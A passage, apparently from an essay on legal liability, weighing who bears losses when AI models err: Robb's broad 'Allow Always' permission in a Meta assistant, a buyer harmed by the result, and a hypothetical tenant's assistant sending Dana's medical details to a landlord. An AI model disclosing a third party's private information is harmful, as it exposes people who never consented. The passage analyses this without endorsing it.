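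Robb's case would still be hard to decide. He chose "Allow Always", but Meta designed the button and could have offered a narrower permission far more easily than millions of users could each have worked out what the broad one covered. The buyer who drove for half an hour had the least chance of preventing the mistake and apparently got nothing.

Meta's terms can divide a loss between Meta and its user, but they can't take away a claim from someone who never accepted them. If the tenant's assistant sends Dana's medical details to the landlord, Dana would have to rely on privacy or negligence law. Dana would also need evidence that the assistant sent them, but the log belongs to the tenant.
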